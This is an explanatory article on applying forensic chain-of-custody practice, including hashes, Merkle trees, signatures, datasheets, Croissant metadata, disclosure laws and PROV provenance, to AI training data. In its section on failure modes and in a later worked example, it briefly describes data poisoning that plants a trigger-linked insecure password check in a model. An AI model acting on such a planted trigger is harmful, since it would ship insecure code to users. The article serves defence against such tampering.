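# Chain of custody standards for AI training and evaluation data

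## What a chain of custody is, and what can go wrong with AI data

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, when they held it, what they did to it, and how someone checked its identity at each handover. The practice comes from criminal justice, where police, laboratories and courts use it to show that the hard drive or bag of powder in the courtroom is the one an officer collected at the scene. AI developers have a similar problem with data. A large model learns from billions of documents, images or recordings that reached its developer through crawlers, brokers, volunteers and contractors, and people outside the company can do little to check what those items were or where they had been. The usual documentation is prose, such as a datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer set questions about its purpose, contents, collection and uses. A custody record, meaning a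 chain of custody kept for a dataset from collection through to use, might offer firmer assurance by letting an auditor check that nobody tampered with the training data, that test questions did not leak, and that the developer had the right to use the material.

A chain of custody shows that an item is the same one the first holder took charge of. It doesn't show whether the contents were true or harmless at that point. If police seize a fraudster's forged ledger and handle it faultlessly, the ledger is still forged when it reaches court. A prosecutor wants the forgery intact, so this guarantee is much more useful in court than it is to a model developer who intends to train on the contents.

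### A seized disk, from desk to courtroom

Suppose police search an accountant's office and find a laptop. The officer who picks it up becomes its first custodian, the person responsible for an item at a given moment, and starts a record on the spot. The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), by a NIST/NIJ panel of US practitioners, lists the minimum contents of such a record. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology; NIJ is the National Institute of Justice, a research agency.) The record needs a unique identifier and a description; the names of everyone who collected, received or transferred the item; the date and time of each movement and of each opening of the package; the places of collection and storage; and the reason for holding the item.

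The officer seals the laptop in a bag with tape that tears if anyone opens it, then signs the bag. A clerk checks the bag into the evidence store and later out to an analyst, and each transfer adds a line to the record. Physical evidence such as a fibre or a bloodstained shirt goes through much the same routine, which *Digital Evidence Bag Selection for P2P Network Investigation* (2014) describes as the model for digital evidence.

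Unlike the shirt, the laptop's disk has to be copied before analysis, because analysts might accidentally alter the original. A technician makes an image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted text, formatting and dates as well as the visible files, and runs both the disk and the image through a hash function. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, so equal hashes mean identical contents. *Digital Evidence Preservation*, a NIST guide for evidence handlers (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), advises hashing as close to collection as possible and storing the hashes apart from the files, beyond the control of the person who examines them. A printout in another office is enough. The laptop goes back into a sealed bag, and the analyst works on the image.

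Before the trial, someone hashes the image again and compares the two values. If they match, the bits are the ones the technician copied. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a single bit lost to a failing drive changes the hash as completely as tampering would. Guttman and colleagues suggest replacing the corrupted file from a second copy. Separate hashes for smaller blocks of the file can also limit the doubt to one part of it. If there is only one copy, the practitioner has to check the custody record and the security of the storage, and judge whether the change was an accident.

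Organisations do not follow the guidance consistently. In the NIST/NIJ committee's 2021 survey of 1,443 evidence handlers, 96 per cent said their organisation tracked custody, but only 66 per cent said the record included why evidence was moved. Of the respondents whose organisation did no tracking, 54 per cent worked in courts.

### What the standard and the courts require

The main international standard is ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), usually known by its number, 27037. It distinguishes the four activities in its title. Identification means finding and documenting potential evidence, collection means gathering the physical items, acquisition means copying the data, and preservation means protecting its integrity. Handling must also meet four requirements. Repeatability means getting the same result again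 in the same setting, and reproducibility means getting it with a different computer or operator. Auditability means that an outsider can evaluate what the handlers did, and justifiability means that the handlers can give reasons for it.

The standard has a clause on chain of custody and an annex on the minimum paperwork for a transfer. It distinguishes spoliation, which is any change that lowers the value of the evidence, from tampering, which is deliberate. It prescribes no particular tool and leaves admissibility to each country's law. A newer European specification, CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), covers incidents such as chemical or nuclear ones. It defines metadata fields for the same facts, namely the holder, the transfer times, the locations and the status of each transfer point.

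In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, acknowledges in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that this is a low standard. The rule gives ten examples of how to meet this standard. None of them mentions a chain of custody, though testimony from people who handled the item falls under the first.

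The support a claim needs depends on what it asserts. "This is a laptop" is easy to support but useless, while "this is the accountant's laptop, unchanged" needs a custody record to support it. *What Authentication Requires* (Johnson, 2025) separates the question of which facts the rule obliges a party to support from the question of how to support them. Anyone who keeps a custody record for a dataset has to answer both.

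Since December 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have let parties authenticate some electronic evidence with a certificate signed by a qualified person instead of witness testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as a server log, if the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a "process of digital identification" authenticates the copy, which usually means comparing hashes. Under both rules, the other side gets written notice and a chance to inspect and object.

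*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives an example in which technician Smith copies a suspect's phone in San Diego and verifies the copy by its hash, and technician Jones examines the copy in Atlanta. Both would have to testify without Rule 902(14), but under the rule Smith's certificate is enough unless the defence disputes it in time. Rule 1003 also admits a duplicate as readily as the original, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make admitting the duplicate unfair.

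A judge can still exclude an item that has a certificate. The defendant in the phone example could object that the messages are hearsay. *CUSTOS* (2026), a proposal for forensic record-keeping in computer networks, acknowledges that hashes and signatures alone do not establish admissibility.

If the chain has a gap, such as a weekend when nobody signed for the laptop, the evidence is usually still admitted and the jury hears about the gap. The US Supreme Court said in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that gaps normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. Missouri courts ask for "reasonable assurance" that nobody altered or substituted the object, according to cases collected in *Requirement of Authentication or Identification*. Pointing out that electronic files are easy to fake is not enough, because an objection needs credible grounds. A serious enough gap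 can still make evidence inadmissible. The NIST/NIJ committee warns that a compromised chain may exclude an item and every subsample taken from it, though this warning comes from practitioners and has no legal force.

Courts can tolerate gaps in a chain of custody because a judge and jury weigh each one. An automated check of a billion files has no judge or jury, so somebody has to decide in advance how large a gap to allow.

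Courts may become stricter about authenticating evidence. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fabrications. If one party showed real grounds for suspecting that an item was fabricated with AI, the other side would have to prove that it was more likely authentic than not. In May 2026 the committee held the draft back, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

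The law also separates authenticity from reliability, though imperfectly. The committee's draft note on another proposed rule, for AI output offered without an expert, says that a Rule 902(13) certificate covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. Under the same note, judges would consider whether the training data behind the output were representative enough for the case at hand. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism of an older provision, which conflates the two ideas by accepting evidence that a process "produces an accurate result." The distinction matters for training data because an authentic file can still be unreliable.

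### From a disk to a dataset

AI developers modify nearly everything they collect, whereas a digital investigation gives nobody a reason to modify the evidence. The developer first crawls web pages, buys an archive or pays people to write examples. Filtering software then removes spam, broken text and unwanted languages, and deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Labelling, which may be done by people or other models, adds categories, ratings or model answers. The developer then mixes the data, deciding how much code to combine with how much prose and which sources to repeat. Training feeds the mixture to the model in batches, and testing scores the trained model on questions that should not have appeared in its training data. The order varies, and some data go through the process several times.

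Each stage writes new files with new hashes, and a filtered file's hash does not link it to the raw page it came from. A custody record for AI data therefore has to show how the data was transformed as well as who held it. Forensic laboratories already record such links on a small scale, whereas a dataset may need billions of them. When a laboratory cuts a piece from a bloodstained shirt for DNA testing, for example, the record links the cutting to the shirt.

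Three things can go wrong along this path.

Poisoning is adding or altering training data to make the model misbehave. Someone might post hundreds of programming tutorials in which one rare function name always appears beside an insecure password check. A model trained on them could write the insecure check whenever a user mentions that function.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. A student posts an exam with worked solutions on a forum, a crawler collects the page, and the model later does well on that exam from memory. Nobody has to intend it. (Forensic manuals use the same word for foreign DNA or dirt on an exhibit, which is a different matter.)

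Unlicensed inclusion is the use of an item in a dataset without permission or another legal ground. For example, a user might upload someone else's photographs to a sharing site under a free licence, and a dataset builder who trusts that licence might include them. The photographs are hard to remove once the dataset has been copied. Guttman and colleagues describe the same problem with material that a warrant did not cover. They write that removing part of a disk image is generally infeasible, so evidence managers have to note the exclusion wherever someone could obtain a copy.

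These failures require different kinds of evidence. Poisoning depends on how an item affects a model, and contamination depends on a comparison between two collections. Unlicensed inclusion depends on facts about people and contracts that inspecting the file can't reveal. The same photograph file can be lawful in one company's dataset and unlawful in another's, so most of the evidence comes from the record of how each company obtained it.

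### Four adversaries

How much protection a record gives depends on who is trying to get round it.

An upstream publisher is whoever first makes the item available, such as a website owner, a data vendor, or the author of those programming tutorials. Publishers control the contents before anyone computes a hash. Guttman and colleagues list a change to the evidence before hashing first among the weaknesses in a digital chain of custody. If a publisher makes such a change, every later hash comparison will still pass. Custody records can still supply a name and a date, so a developer who discovers one bad item can find everything else from the same source.

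An outsider can tamper with files as they pass from one custodian to the next, perhaps on a download server or a mirror site. Hashing works best against this kind of tampering. If the collector has obtained the publisher's hash by a separate route, the altered file's hash won't match it, and the collector can refuse the file.

An employee with legitimate access can alter a file, compute a fresh hash and overwrite the stored one, so that the data and the record still match. Guttman and colleagues also list this weakness, and they recommend keeping the hash where people with access to the evidence cannot change it. In a police laboratory, this advice sensibly treats the examiner as a possible adversary. A hash can show that a file has changed but not who changed it, a distinction central to the custody design in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*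 (2026). Identifying the person responsible requires handlers to sign for what they received and passed on.

The model developer is the hardest custodian to check, because it owns the data, the logs and the machines, and employs everyone who signs the custody record. It could present a flawless record for a dataset it never used, or leave out an embarrassing source. Courts face a similar problem when a party vouches for its own exhibit, and they rely on cross-examination and opposing experts. Some forensic researchers have proposed distributed ledgers, which are records that several parties hold jointly, so that no single custodian can rewrite the history unnoticed. Guttman and colleagues think the overhead is too large for most evidence units. A ledger also holds only what somebody submits to it, so a developer could still leave out the embarrassing source.

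### Hashes, Merkle trees, signatures and commitments

*B-CoC* (2018), a design for digital evidence records, lists four requirements for a custody process: the item stays unaltered, its path is traceable from collection to destruction, everyone who handles it leaves undeniable proof of identity, and nobody can alter the record of handovers. Traditionally, people have used paper forms signed in front of officers to meet these requirements. Cryptography can do much of this for files, as an example with four files will show.

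The standard hash function SHA-256 turns each of the files, A, B, C and D, into a 32-byte value, written H(A), H(B) and so on. Changing a comma in C produces a value that doesn't resemble the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

With the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, an attacker can create two versions of a file that share one hash, have the harmless version checked, and then swap in the other. Because the attacker must craft both versions, this method is of little use to an outsider who wants to replace somebody else's file, but of considerable use to an upstream publisher, who writes the original. Guttman and colleagues accept the older functions where necessary, which is easier to defend for a seized disk than for data downloaded from strangers.

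A Merkle tree combines the four hashes into one. Using ‖ to mean "joined end to end", the builder computes

P = H( H(A) ‖ H(B) )

Q = H( H(C) ‖ H(D) )

R = H( P ‖ Q )

The last value, R, is the Merkle root, a single hash that changes if any file in the collection changes.

Suppose a photographer has C and R and wants to know whether C is in the collection. The dataset's holder sends two values, H(D) and P. The photographer hashes C, joins the result to H(D) and hashes again to get Q. The photographer then joins P to Q, hashes once more and compares the result with R. If they match, the photographer knows that C is in the collection without having seen A, B or D.

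Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of *n* items needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a proof for one item in a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each, plus a note of the item's position. Sending the complete list of hashes would take 32 gigabytes.

Showing that an item is absent is harder. If the builder sorts the hashes before making the tree, the holder can prove absence by showing two neighbouring entries that the missing hash would fall between. The checker also needs some assurance that the sorting was honest. Even then, the proof rules out only an exact copy of the file. A test question with one extra space has a different hash, so a dataset containing it could pass as uncontaminated.

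A digital signature links R to its publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature on R, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both that key and R. This one signature covers all the files, whether there are four or a billion.

The official PDF of the Federal Rules of Evidence ends with a signed statement, dated 1 February 2025, in which the Government Publishing Office attests that the document has not been altered since the office disseminated it. The statement covers only changes made after dissemination, so a document with an earlier misprint would still carry a valid signature. A signature also shows only which key was used, so a thief who copies the private key can produce equally valid signatures.

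A commitment is a published value that binds its author to some data without revealing the data. The root R is almost a commitment, because a developer who publishes R in March cannot swap file C in June without detection. But a plain hash can reveal contents that are easy to guess. Suppose D is a one-word label, either "safe" or "unsafe". The photographer received H(D) as part of the proof for C, and can hash both words to see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer puts a long random string *s* before D, uses H(*s* ‖ D) in the tree instead of H(D), and discloses *s* only to a checker entitled to see D.

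The timing of a commitment matters as much as the mathematics, because a developer who commits after training can commit to any collection. Committing before training makes later changes to the collection detectable, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on that collection.

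## What datasheets and disclosure laws record

The best-known form of dataset documentation is a questionnaire. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where even a capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote a little over fifty questions for a dataset's makers and sorted them into seven groups:

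- Motivation: why the makers created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid.
- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what errors they contain, which items to use for training and which for testing, and whether any are confidential, offensive or personal.
- Collection: how the makers acquired the data and over what period, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
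- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the makers changed, whether they kept the raw data, and whether others can get the software.
- Uses: what people have already done with the dataset, what else it could serve, and what nobody should use it for.
- Distribution: how and when the makers will release it, under what licence, and what restrictions third parties have imposed.
- Maintenance: who hosts it, how to reach them, whether they will correct it, and what happens to old versions.

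Dataset makers are supposed to read every question before they collect any data, then answer each group of questions when they reach the stage it covers. Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers, because they hope writing a datasheet will make people think about what they are doing and perhaps change it.

Some of the questions come close to custody. They ask makers to name the kinds of people who took part in collection, link to the raw data if they saved it, and explain whether any outside resources the dataset relies on will stay constant. But no question asks for a hash, or for the names of everyone who held the files between collection and release. Gebru and colleagues left these out on purpose, writing that they do not intend datasheets for provenance or version tracking, or as proof of what a dataset contains.

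A reader who has the dataset can check some of the answers by counting the items or testing the links, but has to trust the answers about pay, consent or who collected the data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already include some information relevant to security, but that they cover maintenance in general terms and don't specifically address the security of the dataset.

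Gebru and colleagues tried an early draft of the datasheet questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. A datasheet can therefore help someone investigate whether material was included without a licence, since it gives the licence and any known restrictions, but the dataset's makers never have to state that they had the right to use the material.

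### Cards and machine-readable metadata

Several shorter or more specialised formats followed. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for language data, where who the labellers are and what language they grew up speaking can matter. Google released a data card, a lighter version of a datasheet, with its Open Images collection. In the later template from *Data Cards* (2022), producers pick the dataset's purpose from a short list, tag its subject areas and describe only the suitable and unsuitable uses they know of, because nobody could list them all.

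On Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets, the equivalent is a dataset card, a text file that the uploader writes and stores with the data. The platform's template has five sections, which include entries for the data's source, annotation process and licence. It also has separate entries for the people who curated the dataset and the user who added it to the platform. The template covers handlers in more detail than a datasheet does, but it has no entry for what the uploader received or from whom.

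All of these are prose for people to read, whereas Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is metadata for software. *Croissant* (2024) describes it as a layer on top of the data, which can stay in its existing format. The current version, 1.1, dates from 29 January 2026. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every description to include the dataset's name, creator, licence, web address and publication date, along with a list of its files.

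Each file entry can also carry a SHA-256 hash. The hash is optional, but the specification strongly recommends it for versioned datasets. For live datasets, which keep changing, the specification advises leaving out the hash of any file that the makers still expect to update. A stock-price dataset, for example, would have hashes for past years but not for the current one. This avoids constant false alarms but leaves the newest data with the least protection.

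Software still has to test whether the hash makes sense. The specification's own opening example gives two values under the label "sha256", and each is 32 hexadecimal digits long. A real SHA-256 hash has 64, so neither value could match any file, altered or not. (An MD5 hash has 32.)

Version 1.1 also recommends a vocabulary called PROV-O for provenance. A dataset's makers can use it to record a file's source, the process that produced it and the person or program responsible. They can do this for the whole dataset, one file or even a single label. MLCommons (2026) announced that the addition "enables chain-of-custody checks and audits". The vocabulary can hold most of what a custody record needs, and the optional hashes tie the record to exact files. But the provenance entries are also optional, and the required fields don't include a signature. A false entry saying that a file came from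 a clean source is as valid in form as an honest one. OASIS, a standards body, has its own metadata specification for data provenance.

Croissant can express conditions of use as codes, such as "non-commercial use only", so that a program can compare them with a proposed use. The comparison is reliable only if the code is correct, and the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of datasets found that many licences were missing or wrong.

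According to MLCommons, 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata, which Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all embed. A repository can generate this metadata automatically from an existing data card, so the total measures how many datasets sit on platforms with software that supports Croissant, rather than how many makers recorded provenance or hashes. Mistakes in the original card can also pass into the metadata.

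### How much people fill in

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. Only 7,433, or 30.9 per cent, had a dataset card with any content, but these accounted for 95 per cent of downloads. Another 6,578 had an empty card.

The researchers measured completeness by using software to check whether each card contained the template's section titles with any content under them. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0 per cent had all five sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. The test is lenient, since one vague sentence under each title is enough to pass. Section length is more informative. In the top 100 cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70 per cent of the text, while the section on social impact, biases and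 limitations took up 2.1 per cent. The section on how the makers created the dataset, which is closest to a custody record, got little attention at any level of popularity.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) coded 321 dataset cards by hand against 19 subsections. Ten of the subsections were empty in at least 57 per cent of the cards, and only 18 per cent of cards documented who produced the source data. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had found 14 of 17 subsections filled in more than half the time. Part of the gap may come from what each study counted, because Yang and colleagues' high rates for the limitations subsections cover only cards that include a limitations section.

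*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compares several repositories and finds the same pattern. Dataset makers most often complete the section on uses, followed by the one on motivation. The sections on collection and processing are completed least often, and often contain no information. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a custody record from existing documentation, because the record would have to start with those two stages.

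None of these studies tested whether the answers were true.

The companies that train the largest models disclose even less about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results.

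Twelve of the indicators concern data acquisition, such as the five largest licensed sources or the name of the company's crawler, and the average score on these was 31 per cent. Five more concern the data's size, language mix, subject mix, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. The average on these was 15 per cent. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero, and three others earned a single point for disclosing the size. So at least 11 of the 13 companies got no credit for third-party access, the indicator that matters most for an audit. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not rule out contamination in the published test scores.

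IBM earned every point in both groups, so at least one commercial developer can disclose this much. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage other developers from doing the same. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had replaced 55 of the indicators and made some of the rest stricter, so the fall doesn't reliably show that companies became more secretive. The index covers models current in May 2025, before either of the main disclosure laws applied.

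### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a European Commission form. The Commission released the form on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Providers must identify themselves and the model, give the types and sizes of data, and list their sources under headings for public datasets, licensed private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* adds that they must describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

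According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers must list the websites that supplied the most scraped data. They can disclose less about licensed data. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the form sets a minimum and that providers must publish the summary on their website and wherever they publicly distribute the model, by the time the model enters the EU market.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to check compliance, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission will not audit the content itself, according to a WilmerHale article on Mondaq. It can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. Because officials will not routinely compare training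 datasets with the summaries, a provider who leaves out an embarrassing source is at risk mainly if an outsider has other reasons to suspect it.

At first, few providers published summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five as of 12 January 2026, after what they describe as an exhaustive search. There were many more by the time enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, when about 20 models still lacked a summary that the group thought was due. The approaching deadline probably explains much of the increase.

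California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its terms. Developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 must post a "high-level summary" on their websites covering 12 topics. These include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how many data points they contain, with ranges allowed;
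- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data, and how it cleaned or processed it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

AB 2013 does not exempt small companies. It sets no penalty of its own, and according to a legislative committee's analysis, the state would likely enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

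The published summaries are brief. OpenAI's covers all its systems together and lists broad groups of sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad groups. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her drawings might learn the name of a source and a range of dates, as Popular AI points out, but AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

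xAI has sued to stop California enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the state is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that forced disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. The state's brief, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports, claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency. A district judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One of the appeal judges asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

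### The dispute over summaries

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) argues that laws of this kind require the wrong thing. He calls the early disclosures vague and describes them with the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater." He thinks extra detail might not help, because a list of contents doesn't show why a company chose one source over another or how its crawler prioritizes pages. He also objects that people write dataset documentation afterward, turning a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story.

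A custody record would answer only the last of these objections. Custodians make their entries as each step happens, so an auditor can see that a company ran a filter three times with different settings before keeping the result. The entries won't show why the company chose the third setting unless somebody writes down the reason. Orr's doubt about more detailed disclosure therefore applies to custody records as well as summaries.

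One decent argument for summaries is that they protect trade secrets. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. CADE notes that the Commission asks for narrative rather than technical detail partly to protect such secrets. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason not to keep a detailed record, because a company could show the record to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality and publish only a commitment to it.

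Another argument against a work-by-work list is that it would take far more time to write than a datasheet, and Gebru and colleagues concede that even a datasheet always takes time. California legislators have been considering a separate bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin argues, in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), that the information often doesn't exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it. He is right that no one can easily reconstruct it years later. A crawler that logged the address, time and hash of every page would make part of the job much easier, but the log still wouldn't show who owns the copyright.

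Summaries are also readable. A hospital manager choosing between two models can use a page of plain description, but not a billion hashes. California similarly argues that the disclosures help people compare systems and see where biases might come from.

### A datasheet beside a custody record

The table compares a datasheet with a custody record that custodians have kept in full.

| | Datasheet | Custody record |
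|---|---|---|
| Author | The dataset's makers | Each custodian, for that custodian's own steps |
| Time of writing | During creation if the makers follow the guidance, otherwise afterwards | At each collection, transfer and processing step |
| Unit described | The dataset as a whole | Each file or item, and the step that produced it |
| Link to exact bytes | None in the standard questions | A hash of each file, or a Merkle root for the collection |
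| Record of handlers | The kinds of people who collected the data, and a contact for maintenance | Every holder from collection to use, with dates and times |
| Way to detect a false entry | Compare the answer with the data, where the data can settle it | Recompute the hashes, check the signatures, and compare both parties' accounts of each handover |

The last row makes the custody record look slightly better than it is, because comparing accounts works only when a handover has two independent parties. There is no second party when a developer collects, filters and uses its own data.

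Croissant has fields for hashes and for who handled the data, but each dataset's creator decides whether to use them.

### An accurate datasheet on an altered dataset

Suppose a university team pays contractors to write 200,000 answers to programming questions. The team writes a datasheet that gives the number of answers, the contractors' pay, the wording of their consent and the licence. It also reports that reviewers found errors in 2 per cent of the answers, and it warns against using the data to train tools that write security software. Every statement in it is true. The team puts the archive of answers and the datasheet on a download server.

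An attacker breaks into the server and edits 200 of the answers to include the insecure password check from the earlier example of poisoned tutorials, but does not change the datasheet.

A developer who downloads the archive can compare it with the datasheet line by line and find nothing wrong. The archive still has 200,000 answers in the same format and under the same licence. The error rate has risen from 2 per cent to at most 2.1 per cent. The contractors received the stated pay and gave the stated consent. If the developer reads 500 answers at random, the chance of seeing at least one altered answer is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and the developer would then have to notice that the password check was bad.

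A hash of the archive, published somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, would expose the change at once. If the team also kept a hash of every answer, it could work out which 200 had changed. The list of hashes would take 6.4 megabytes.

If one of the contractors had written the 200 bad answers, the hash would still match, as it does when an upstream publisher poisons the data. The datasheet wouldn't help trace the answers either, because it describes the contractors only as a group. A custody record could name the author of each answer.

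The datasheet still gives the developer necessary information that a hash cannot. The archive might be exactly as the team released it and still be the wrong data for a security tool, and only the team's warning gives the developer a reason to think so. Similarly, a custody record can show that a signed consent form existed on a certain date, while Gebru and colleagues ask for the exact wording people agreed to and whether they can withdraw. In their sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of photographs, they state that it was made for deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Someone planning to use it to guess people's ages would want to know that, even if the custody record for every photograph were complete and correct.

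The team could also hash the datasheet and include it in the same Merkle tree as the answers. Otherwise an attacker who wanted the data to end up in security software could delete the warning without changing any of the 200,000 answers.

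## Recording a dataset's history in a formal provenance model

Croissant 1.1 recommends the PROV-O vocabulary, which is one version of PROV, a provenance model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. A provenance model provides a formal vocabulary and rules for recording provenance so that software can query and check it. A datasheet might say that the dataset's makers removed duplicates from a web crawl, leaving the reader to guess which files they processed. PROV records the same step as a few short statements that name the input file, the process, and the output file. A program can follow these statements from a finished dataset back to its sources.

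PROV grew out of scientific computing rather than AI. Around 2006, researchers began to agree that they needed a uniform way to record provenance (Missier, 2016, *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities*). They tested an early model by having different laboratory systems exchange records to see whether any information was lost.

### Entities, activities and agents

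*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the W3C document that defines the model, describes three types of thing. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

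The "fixed aspects" matter for datasets because datasets keep changing. If a developer adds a thousand pages to a crawl, the larger crawl is a new entity with its own history. Location can also be a fixed aspect. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge are two entities, and the drive between the cities is an activity that uses one and generates the other. A custody record can treat a handover the same way, as a transfer that uses "archive at the publisher" and generates "archive at the developer". PROV has no specific statement for a change of custodian, so record keepers have to agree on a convention like this one.

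These are the relations that a dataset's record needs most:

- `used(activity, entity)`: the activity took the entity as an input.
- `wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity)`: the activity produced the entity.
- `wasDerivedFrom(new, old)`: the new entity came from the old one by transformation, update or construction.
- `wasAttributedTo(entity, agent)`: the agent bears responsibility for the entity.
- `wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent, plan)`: the agent had a role in the activity, and may have been following a plan.
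- `actedOnBehalfOf(delegate, principal)`: one agent worked for another, which keeps some of the responsibility.
- `hadMember(collection, entity)`: the entity belongs to the collection.

Derivation is subtle because an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. A filtering program might likewise read a whole crawl and reject every page, so its output would not derive from that crawl. Whoever writes the PROV record decides whether one entity derives from another.

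### A small pipeline

Suppose a developer has a crawl of a cooking forum (`s1`), a crawl of a news site (`s2`) and an archive licensed from a magazine publisher (`s3`). An engineer filters all three into one file, removes the duplicates, and mixes the result according to a recipe that repeats each magazine text twice. PROV has a notation for people to read, in which the history looks like this:

```
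entity(s1)
entity(s2)
entity(s3)
wasAttributedTo(s3, publisher)

used(filter, s1)
used(filter, s2)
used(filter, s3)
wasGeneratedBy(clean, filter)
wasDerivedFrom(clean, s1)
wasDerivedFrom(clean, s2)
wasDerivedFrom(clean, s3)

used(dedup, clean)
wasGeneratedBy(unique, dedup)
wasDerivedFrom(unique, clean)

used(mix, unique)
wasGeneratedBy(training, mix)
wasDerivedFrom(training, unique)
wasAssociatedWith(mix, engineer, recipe)
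actedOnBehalfOf(engineer, developer)
```

These nineteen statements form a graph. Entities, activities and agents are its points, and each relation is an arrow from a result back to something it depended on. The main path is

training → mix → unique → dedup → clean → filter → s1, s2, s3

An auditor who follows the arrows from `training` will reach the news site. The site is only a possible ancestor of the training file, because deduplication might have removed every text that came from it. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) includes no rule for chaining derivations together, so software can't infer `wasDerivedFrom(training, s2)`.

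To trace each text to its source, the developer needs an entity for each text as well as for each file. A billion texts passing through three steps would need three billion derivation statements, or about 300 gigabytes at 100 bytes each. Missier warns that a record can grow far bigger than the data it describes if it also keeps the intermediate files.

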